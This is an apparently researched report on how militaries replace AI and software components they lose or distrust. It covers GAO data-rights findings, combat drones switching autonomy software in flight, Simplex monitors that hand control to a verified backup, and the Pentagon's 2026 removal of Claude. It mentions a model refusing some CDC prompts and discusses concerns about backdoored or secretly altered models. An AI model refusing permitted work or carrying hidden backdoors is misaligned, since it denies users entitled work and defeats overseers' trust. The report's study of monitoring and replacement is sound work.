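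The Stand-in Attack Weapon suggests that pressure from leaders can work, at least when funding comes with it. But leaders often change during the 12 years a major program may take, and similar instructions since 1994 have had inconsistent results. The legal duty remains in force regardless of Pentagon policy.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress also strengthened the definition of MOSA to require non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces, according to War on the Rocks. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* that the final act left out "right to repair" language that some members of Congress had wanted. The House committee chairman's proposal for fiscal 2027, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, included a section on MOSA and technical data rights.

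GAO had also asked Congress to clarify the government's rights to manufacturing data it needs for maintenance. In September 2026, GAO reported that it had found no action on that request. Its three recommendations to the Pentagon on data rights were still open.

### Replacing a part because the operator distrusts it

The audit considers replacement as a way to add new technology, respond to new threats, deal with worn-out parts and save money through competition. It does not study replacing a part because the operator no longer trusts it. A program could do well by GAO's measures and still be unprepared for such a replacement, because most replacements happen while the old supplier is willing to help.

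Two cases in GAO's report on data rights show how much programs can depend on their suppliers' help. F-35 officials have to use the contractor's computer systems to see the most current technical data. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a small Navy warship, a repair company would not replace a broken crane motor without the original manufacturer present, and the Navy waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer to become available. In a dispute, a supplier might refuse to come, or might cut off access to the data. If an attacker had compromised the supplier, the data might be unreliable. To prepare for these situations, an operator would need its own checked copy of the interface data and evidence that another company could build and install a replacement without the original supplier's help.

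The possibility of distrust also changes the cost-benefit analysis that GAO wants programs to do. An open interface would then be partly insurance, and its value would depend on how likely the operator is to need a new supplier and how much harm it would suffer if it could not switch. By that standard, an open interface for the B-52 radar could have been worth $40 million to $60 million even if the Air Force never expected to recover the money through cheaper upgrades.

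## Combat drones that change autonomy software in flight

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) to fly alongside its crewed fighters. They are meant to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots they accompany. General Atomics and Anduril each build one type. The Air Force buys the mission software under separate contracts, so it can replace the software without replacing the aircraft. On February 24, 2026, one of the drones switched from one company's software to another's in flight. The switch worked, but under much easier conditions than an operator would face when replacing software it no longer trusted.

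### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Each drone has two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy decides what it does on its mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* gives the example of a takeoff, where a human gives the order and the mission autonomy has the flight autonomy carry it out. In the Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the drones, compared mission autonomy to the pilot in the seat.

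The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the Air Force owns and published in July 2026, specifies how the layers connect. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) describes A-GRA as a messaging standard that works with any type of aircraft. It connects mission autonomy to flight autonomy, to the people and systems that give the drone its orders, and to equipment such as sensors. The messages include changes to the mission plan, zones that limit where the drone may go, authorizations, acknowledgments and status reports.

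A-GRA draws on an older government standard for command messages, described in Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*. Liu and Noble acknowledge that UCI has no common implementation. Weapon programs write their own extensions to it, so two programs that both use UCI still need translation software to exchange messages. The next version is supposed to fix this with a core set of messages for every program.

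According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker puts the layers together and also builds the flight autonomy. This gives it a lot of influence. Anduril, for example, had to integrate Shield AI's program while developing a rival one. There is no sign that Anduril did this badly, but if the Air Force came to distrust Anduril, changing the mission autonomy would still leave the Air Force dependent on the company for the flight autonomy and for help installing the new program.

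Separating the layers should also reduce retesting, because engineers can update the mission autonomy without changing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. In *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the U.S. Air Force promises updates "without impacting airworthiness". Liu and Noble promise only a reduced impact, which is more plausible because a new mission program can still send an airworthy drone into another aircraft's path.

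### The flight of February 24, 2026

In ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), Anduril describes a flight by a YFQ-44A, the prototype of its drone. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's program, Lattice, which went through the same test points before the aircraft landed. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind's tests included handling changes to the mission and some basic operational behaviors.

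Other drones have also switched autonomy software in flight. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports an earlier test in which an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ flew combat maneuvers under Hivemind and then returned to Northrop's own software, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

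These flights show that programs from different companies can control the same aircraft through a common interface, but they are weaker evidence that the programs behave alike. Both programs completed the test points on the YFQ-44A, but neither company's announcement gives scores or compares how the programs flew. Jensen told the panel that the programs and aircraft differ in what they can do. A pilot flying beside the drone would need to know about those differences, especially because the Air Force intends the pilot's control screen to stay the same whichever program is running.

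The flight also did not test most of what would make an emergency replacement difficult. The engineers had planned the switch, and it came after Hivemind had finished its tests, not in the middle of a maneuver. Neither program was malfunctioning, so nobody had to detect a fault or take control away from a faulty program. Both programs were already integrated with the aircraft. Anduril and Shield AI had worked together for several months, running many simulations and then testing the software with the aircraft's hardware on the ground.

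Officials and companies give times for changing software that range from hours to weeks, but they are often timing different jobs. Open Arsenal says that developers can move mission autonomy between types of aircraft in hours instead of months. A Shield AI executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. An Air Force colonel says that replacing a human-machine interface once took four months and now takes less than five hours in the laboratory (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). These figures may not include the testing an air force would want before trusting the new software in combat. An operator with no second program on board should probably plan for a change to take weeks or months.

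### Six suppliers under contract

In June 2026, the Air Force ordered production versions of both drones and chose suppliers for their mission autonomy software. It plans to buy more than 150 of the drones by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000 CCA. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that received a basic six-year software contract: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. All six must keep their software compliant with A-GRA.

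Three of the six, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, also won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The first phase should end around December 2026. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the companies for the second phase and choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the purchase, told reporters that the Air Force can still order licenses from any of the six companies at any time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* reports that the Air Force also plans a large fly-off after three years, when it could change supplier.

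The contract also gives suppliers a reason to keep improving their software. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software meets users' needs, based on their feedback and its performance.

Anduril's selection suggests that the competition is open to new suppliers. In February, the Air Force was not considering Lattice for this first group of drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Four months later, Lattice, which Anduril had developed with its own money, was one of the three finalists. Anduril also builds one of the aircraft, so a small software company might find it harder to enter so late.

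The drones have since taken on more demanding tasks. A YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile in July, according to an Air Force caption (Healy, 2026, *Planes over water*). In October, an F-22 directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Shield AI says that Hivemind flew several CCA in formation on October 26 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). The drones also practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

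These results come from the Air Force and its suppliers, just as the early figures on the Navy's sonar came from the people who ran that program. They show progress in what the drones can do, but not whether one program could take over from another during such tasks. That would be a much harder test than the one in February, because a program taking over a formation would need the other drones' positions and the next moves they had coordinated.

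### What an emergency change would need

Simplex is an established design for taking control away from faulty software while a machine is moving. Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed it in the 1990s. A Simplex system has a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor. The main controller performs well but is too complex to verify fully. The backup does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify that it will keep the machine safe. The monitor checks measurements such as position and speed, and hands control to the backup before the machine reaches a state the backup could not recover from.

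To build the monitor, engineers first work out the recoverable states, which are all the states from which the backup can keep the machine within its safety limits. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the main controller could take the machine out of those states before the backup has control, and if so, it switches to the backup. The monitor does not have to diagnose a fault or even establish that there is one.

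Suppose a drone is flying at 250 meters per second straight toward the edge of its assigned airspace, and the backup can make a level turn at a bank angle of 60 degrees. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle, which gives about 3.7 kilometers here. If the monitor checks once a second and the handover takes another second, the drone could travel a further 0.5 kilometers before it starts to turn. The monitor has to switch to the backup at least 4.2 kilometers from the edge, and slightly earlier in practice because the drone needs time to roll into the turn. The main program may have been about to turn anyway, in which case the switch was unnecessary. Faster checks and a faster handover would let the monitor switch later and interrupt working software less often.

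Lattice would be a poor Simplex backup for Hivemind because it does the same complicated job and would be just as hard to verify. A basic routine that holds the drone in a safe area or flies it home would be better. In an emergency, the monitor would switch to this routine within a second or so, and people could then decide whether to start another mission program. The February flight demonstrated something like the second step.

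The basic routine would also need a way to take control that does not depend on the faulty program, because a fault or an attacker could otherwise prevent the handover. For the same reason, the monitor should run separately from that program and take its measurements directly from the aircraft's instruments.

A replacement mission program would need current information about the mission, but some of the old program's records might be wrong. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, AI agents picked up bad habits from their predecessors' records. A drone's new program is less exposed to this problem because it can get much of its information from the sensors and ask the pilot to confirm the orders. It should not rely on the old program's list of hostile aircraft, but rebuilding that list takes time, and the drone might be of little use in a fight until the new list is finished.

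Neither announcement of the February flight describes a monitor that could have forced the switch. The Air Force is working on related problems. Liu and Noble list error handling among the high-priority objectives for A-GRA's flight tests. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs is helping develop the parts of A-GRA that would let an aircraft detect faults and recover from failures.

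### Deciding that the software is at fault

A monitor can act in time to prevent a collision, but it can only enforce limits that engineers have defined. A drone can follow the wrong aircraft at a safe distance, or start wasting its missiles on poor targets, without breaking any of those limits. A person has to judge whether such behavior makes sense, and people react much more slowly than a monitor.

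The pilot directing the drone is the obvious person to do it. The pilot gives commands on a tablet and gets reports over a radio link, so a drone that ignores an order should be easy to notice if the link is working. Subtle faults are harder to notice. Jensen said that managing the drones while flying is currently mentally demanding. Helfrich told the panel that pilots in the simulator first wanted to see and control everything the drone did, then asked for less information as they came to trust it. Having less information makes their workload manageable but also leaves them with less evidence that something is wrong.

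The Air Force also expects control of a drone to pass among several people, perhaps dozens, during a mission. Each might see one odd decision and dismiss it. Unless someone collects these observations, people may not notice the pattern until several flights later.

Finding the cause can take even longer. After test flights, software engineers have had to search through code and results to explain what the mission autonomy did. Jensen said this would not work in an ordinary pilots' debriefing. He would like to ask a language model why the drone acted as it did. The answer would be useful only if it reflected the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but wrong explanation could lead the Air Force to keep a faulty program or remove a good one.

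If 100 drones run the same program, they all have the same fault, and the Air Force must decide whether one strange incident is enough to stop using the program everywhere. Acting too early could ground a large part of the fleet or leave it with a less capable program in the middle of a war, while acting too late could allow the accident to happen again. An enemy who knew what triggered a change of program could also try to cause one. The Air Force would benefit from deciding beforehand who can suspend a program, what evidence they need, and what the drones should run in the meantime.

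### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, General Atomics' prototype drone, crashed shortly after takeoff in California. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and technical authorities approved changes to the software before flights resumed on May 21.

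*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), based on an interview with David Alexander, reports that the company's standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but on aircraft that do not maneuver hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new one that could handle a fighter's sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft, and it had made only about 43 flights. Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot, a type that uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work out which control movements will produce the desired motion. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the control movements will be wrong too.

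The fault was almost certainly below the layer that the Air Force can exchange. An autopilot that controls the aircraft's basic motion fits Helfrich's description of flight autonomy, which the aircraft maker supplies. Neither General Atomics nor Alexander blames the mission autonomy. Installing Hivemind or Lattice would have left the autopilot and its error in place.

The accident also shows a difficulty in applying Simplex to these drones. The backup has to be more trustworthy than the software it replaces, and any backup that flies the aircraft through its normal autopilot depends on that autopilot being sound. The YFQ-42A's autopilot was new and complicated. A separate, simpler autopilot might have helped, but only if it did not use the same wrong figures for weight and balance. It would also have needed to take over very quickly, because an aircraft that has just taken off has little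 height in which to recover.

The mission autonomy may also have to pass information about weight to the flight autonomy. Launching a missile makes the aircraft lighter and can change its balance, and the flight autonomy needs this information whichever mission program ordered the launch. Engineers testing a new mission program would therefore have to check that it reports such events correctly, even though they had not changed the flight autonomy.

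The Air Force had no second supplier for the YFQ-42A's autopilot, so it had to wait about six weeks for General Atomics to fix it. The pause applied only to the YFQ-42A, not to the Air Force's second type of drone. Buying two types of aircraft with separately developed flight autonomy is expensive, but it protects against faults that changing the mission autonomy cannot fix. Helfrich said the crash did not influence the decision to order both types in June.

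### Why combat drones are a favorable case

Mission autonomy is easier to replace than most AI components, partly because its tasks are narrow. The Air Force can have two programs patrol the same area or intercept the same target, then compare the results. It also requires suppliers to show in simulation that their programs can fly both types of drone, so it can find some problems before a flight. A language model used across a military headquarters would be harder to compare with its replacement because its users could ask it almost anything.

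This advantage may shrink. Jensen said his unit treats the software like a student pilot, starting with basics such as staying in its airspace and avoiding other aircraft. The goal is a program as good as a highly skilled fighter pilot. Such a program would face many more situations than the Air Force could test, and two programs that performed equally well in tests could behave differently in combat.

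Jensen would also like suppliers to fix a problem overnight, so that the drone flies with new software the next morning. He thinks this is achievable but may be some way off. Overnight fixes would be valuable in a war, but the Navy's sonar program struggled to test new versions even when they came every year or two. To use them, the Air Force would need automated tests that catch most regressions before the morning flight.

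Owning the interface also lets the Air Force give A-GRA to a new supplier without first buying the rights from an old one. The need to buy such rights held back several of the weapon programs GAO examined. The Air Force can also change the standard when tests reveal a gap, but every change creates work for the suppliers, including those whose programs are not in use. Liu and Noble report that A-GRA's developers had to rework their test software to keep up with revisions of the standard.

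The Air Force's strongest protection is that it is paying several suppliers to develop working programs at the same time. This will be harder to maintain after summer 2027, when it chooses a primary supplier. It can still order licenses under its contracts with the other companies, but their programs may not work with the latest aircraft, weapons and version of A-GRA. If nobody pays to keep a second program up to date, replacing the first could again take months of integration. The Air Force could avoid this by paying the runner-up to keep its program integrated with both drones, and by regularly flying that program on some of the aircraft.

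## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In March 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's model Claude from all its systems within 180 days. The order followed a dispute with the company over contract terms, and nobody alleged that a malfunction of the model had caused the dispute. The department had to replace a component that many of its users liked, and it had no substitute in place. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, whereas the Air Force had several companies developing software for its combat drones.

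### A dispute over terms of use

The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts in the order.

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

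In fall 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new AI portal for the department's staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

The department argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes a department statement saying it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits only if the department called for permission each time. He also said an Anthropic executive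 had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department the company did not object to that use.

Amodei gave the department two reasons for keeping the limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also said the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the department used the model.

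At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call the model unsafe or insecure. The government's lawyers later pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

### The designation as a supply-chain risk

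Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the department's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Department of Defense and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

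News reports date the designation differently because the announcement, the decision and the notice came on different days. Hegseth announced it on February 27 and made the formal determination on March 3, the date in the caption of an April order in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic received notice by letter on March 4. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, by September 1.

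One of the two laws the department used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memo dated March 2, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

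Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. An installed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

The government then relied on the argument that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. This is a reasonable technical concern, because tests could miss a change that takes effect only in rare conditions. But it applies to every supplier's models, and the court recorded the government's concession that Claude was in itself no riskier than other models whose workings are hidden. The remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic.

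A customer who trusts an installed model but not its supplier could keep the model and refuse new versions, but the model would soon be out of date. The department wanted frequent updates. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

### Conflicting rulings in two courts

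Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first enacted in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures while the case continued | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
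| Main ruling | August 27: found the measures unlawful | September 25: upheld the designation |
| Next step | The government's appeal against the March ruling was on hold in August | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on October 13 |

The district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that the company met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The court noted that on March 4, a day after the determination, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

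The appeals court deferred more to the department. In April, it weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, it ruled two to one for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the 2018 act.

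The appeals case was still open in mid-November. Seventeen former US officials have asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

The litigation did not stop the department from replacing Claude. The district court's March order expressly allowed the department to move to other suppliers. The court's final order does too, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

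### Exchanging the model

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked access on February 27, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies switched Claude off, which is easier than replacing it. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

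The military could not simply switch Claude off because it was using the model in the war with Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for intelligence analysis and targeting. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used the two together to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models". This is plausible for the swap itself. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and was not directly connected to weapons, so engineers had fewer connections to change.

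But Cameron Stanley, the department's own AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Stanley and the source close to Palantir may both have been right, because most of the work came before and after the swap.

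### Approval for classified networks

A new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27, OpenAI announced a deal to provide its models for those networks, but the models still had to pass the reviews. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months.

Systems that use a model may need new approval too. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one contractor said recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

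The department moved faster than Saunders's estimate. On May 1, less than two months after the removal order, it increased the number of AI suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. It was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Besides authorizing a supplier, someone has to check each system that will use the new model.

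It is unclear how much of the time saved came from better procedures and how much from less checking. Since January, the department has had a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry, who generally support removing unnecessary barriers, say the department did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match the larger number of suppliers. They warn that operators will learn to distrust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. As with the Navy's sonar, faster installation may have left the department knowing less about what it installed.

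### Rebuilding prompts and workflows

Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

Some of this work would probably remain usable after a change of model. Ordinary code runs the same whichever tool wrote it, but prompts tuned to Claude would need testing with its replacement. Pentagon developers also said they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Meanwhile, one official said, staff did some of Claude's former tasks by hand in programs such as Excel.

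Contractors also did not know whether the order covered products that Claude had helped to make but that no longer used it. Trade associations told the district court that their members had no clear guidance on this. If the department's concern was that Anthropic might cut off the service, code Claude had already written was harmless. If the department believed that Anthropic might have planted hidden flaws, someone would have to find and check all of that code, which would be far more work than replacing the model.

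The department also seems to have lacked a full list of what depended on Claude. After deciding to remove Anthropic's products, it had to order contractors to assess and report their use of them. GAO had found a similar gap in weapon programs, many of which had not identified their replaceable parts in advance.

Some of the delay was deliberate. One technologist at the Pentagon said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new supplier or keep their systems ready for Claude's return. Delaying made sense for people who expected the dispute to end, but it left less time to test the replacements.

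### Retraining users

Kahn worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes after the change, while the new model made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, until users learned the new model's weaknesses. Users who had built the most elaborate workflows around Claude had the most to relearn.

Users could pass on more errors after the switch even if the replacement is more accurate overall. Suppose Claude often got dates wrong but rarely confused place names, and its replacement does the opposite. An analyst who still checks dates carefully and trusts place names could miss more errors than before. Telling users about the new model's typical errors would reduce this risk, but the department would first have to test the model well enough to find them.

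Some users also did not want to switch. One contractor told Reuters that the department's career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI. The contractor considered Claude the best model and said that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Reuters's sources work closely with these tools, but they were few and mostly anonymous, and people often dislike losing a tool they know.

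### How much had moved by September 2026

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models and that the department would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he meant work on classified systems. Michael added that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. If he meant at least two months earlier, Palantir finished within about four months of the removal order.

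Four months is much longer than a simple swap would take but shorter than some people had feared in March. The overall figure is harder to interpret because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. The last 10% could include the hardest cases. The department had also narrowly missed its original September 1 deadline.

Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Reuters had heard otherwise in March, but both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI had released new versions in the meantime and users had had time to adjust. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, because he had written the memorandum that justified it.

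Toh and Mullins (2026) took a different view in late October. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, they wrote that the department was struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems, and that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. They support the first claim with links to two reports from March, which are weak evidence of the situation after Michael's statement, but their doubt about the replacement is harder to dismiss.

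Neither Michael nor Toh and Mullins cite a test that compares the department's work before and after the change. The department could run one much as the Navy did with its sonar recordings, by giving Claude and its replacement the same past intelligence questions and having analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It could keep the grading secret and still publish whether the new model had done better. The test would be easiest before the removal was complete, because the department would need to run Claude.

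### Rules against lock-in and the move to several models

The government had already recognized the risk of depending on one AI supplier. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to protect themselves from vendor lock-in when buying AI. It suggested contract terms that let an agency move its data and models elsewhere, require the supplier to pass on knowledge, and make prices clear. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, so it did not protect the Pentagon where it depended most on Claude. It also covers only purchases that agencies began in about October 2025 or later.

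Michael called the department's reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. His main concern was that a single supplier could fall behind its competitors. By contrast, Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. It said this within days of the designation, before it could have finished replacing Claude.

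The department has since added suppliers on its unclassified systems too. It launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, and added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department would continue to build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock".

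Offering several models makes it easier to stop using one, but users can still come to depend on one product. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil lets staff create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot set up for a specific job. OpenAI sees them as useful for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. If an office builds dozens of these and the department later drops OpenAI, the office will have to recreate them in Gemini or Grok. It could reduce that work by keeping its instructions and example documents outside ChatGPT and occasionally trying them on another model.

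### Delays an open interface would have removed

An open interface would have helped most with replacing the model, which was probably already the quickest stage. If developers had also linked their agents to databases through a common standard, a new model could have used the same links, but the developers would still have had to test how it used them.

With an interface standard, the security reviews would still have taken about as long, because reviewers need to examine the new model and its supplier however the model connects. Analysts would still have had to learn the new model's weaknesses, and contractors would still have needed guidance on what to do with code that Claude had written. Staff who were waiting for a settlement would have kept waiting.

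A second approved model would probably have saved more time. The department authorized seven more suppliers within two months once it had a strong reason to, so it could presumably have authorized at least one before the dispute. If Palantir had also kept Maven's prompts working with that model, the department could have moved its most urgent work first and tested the rest more slowly. The department would have had to pay for integration and testing it might never have needed, much as the Air Force does when it supports several suppliers of drone software.

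One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API access, so other programs cannot send requests to its models, and staff cannot build agents or use the models in their email. The same official pays for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it could replace four hours on government systems. This was one person's estimate, and it reflects the limits of the portal as well as any difference between the models. But because the portal offers little beyond chat, staff also have fewer workflows to rebuild if a model has to be removed. Adding API access would make the models more useful but harder to replace.

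The department had no second model, but it was replacing Claude under fairly favorable conditions. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change, and the department could keep using Claude for months while it prepared. An operator that found a backdoor in its only approved model would have to either keep using the compromised model or do the work by hand.

### Dependence on the platform

The department can now choose among several models, but for Maven it still relies on Palantir to install them and to adapt the prompts and workflows. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn this data into target recommendations.

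This dependence predates the removal of Claude. Palantir took over Google's contract for the wider Maven project after Google withdrew in 2018. The removal made Palantir's role more important because the company had to carry out the change during a war. By Michael's account, it did so within months, and that speed is an advantage of having one company responsible for the whole platform. Palantir also has a commercial reason to make models easy to exchange, since its position is stronger if no single model company is essential to its product.

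A dispute with Palantir would be harder to resolve the same way. The department would have to move the data, rebuild the connections to sensors and other systems, and retrain users on a new platform, possibly without the old supplier's help. A public or government-owned interface between Maven and its models would not make this much easier. The department would need similar interfaces for the data and workflows, and the right to give them to another company.

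Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems. They accept that the government would still buy commercial technology and that building this expertise would be costly and inefficient at first. The department could begin by keeping its own usable copies of Maven's data, prompts and test cases, and asking a second company to show it can use them to run a small part of the work.

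## What happens to applications when a model is retired

The Pentagon replaced Claude because of an unusual dispute, but developers regularly have to replace models because suppliers retire them. Most applications send their requests to a model on the supplier's computers, so their owners cannot keep using it after the supplier shuts it down. They have to switch to another model, usually by a date announced months earlier. Retirements therefore show how a wide range of developers cope with replacing an AI component.

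A retirement is also easier to handle than a loss of trust, because developers can compare a replacement with the old model until the shutdown date. The supplier recommends a successor and often publishes instructions for moving to it. Developers who struggle even with this help would probably find it harder to replace a model that an attacker had altered, although they might respond sooner to an emergency than to an email about a retirement.

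### Common request formats and abstraction layers

A request to a language model contains the model's name, instructions, a conversation, a list of tools the model may call, and settings such as the maximum reply length. Suppliers format this information differently, so an application written for one supplier needs some translation of its requests before it can use another's models.

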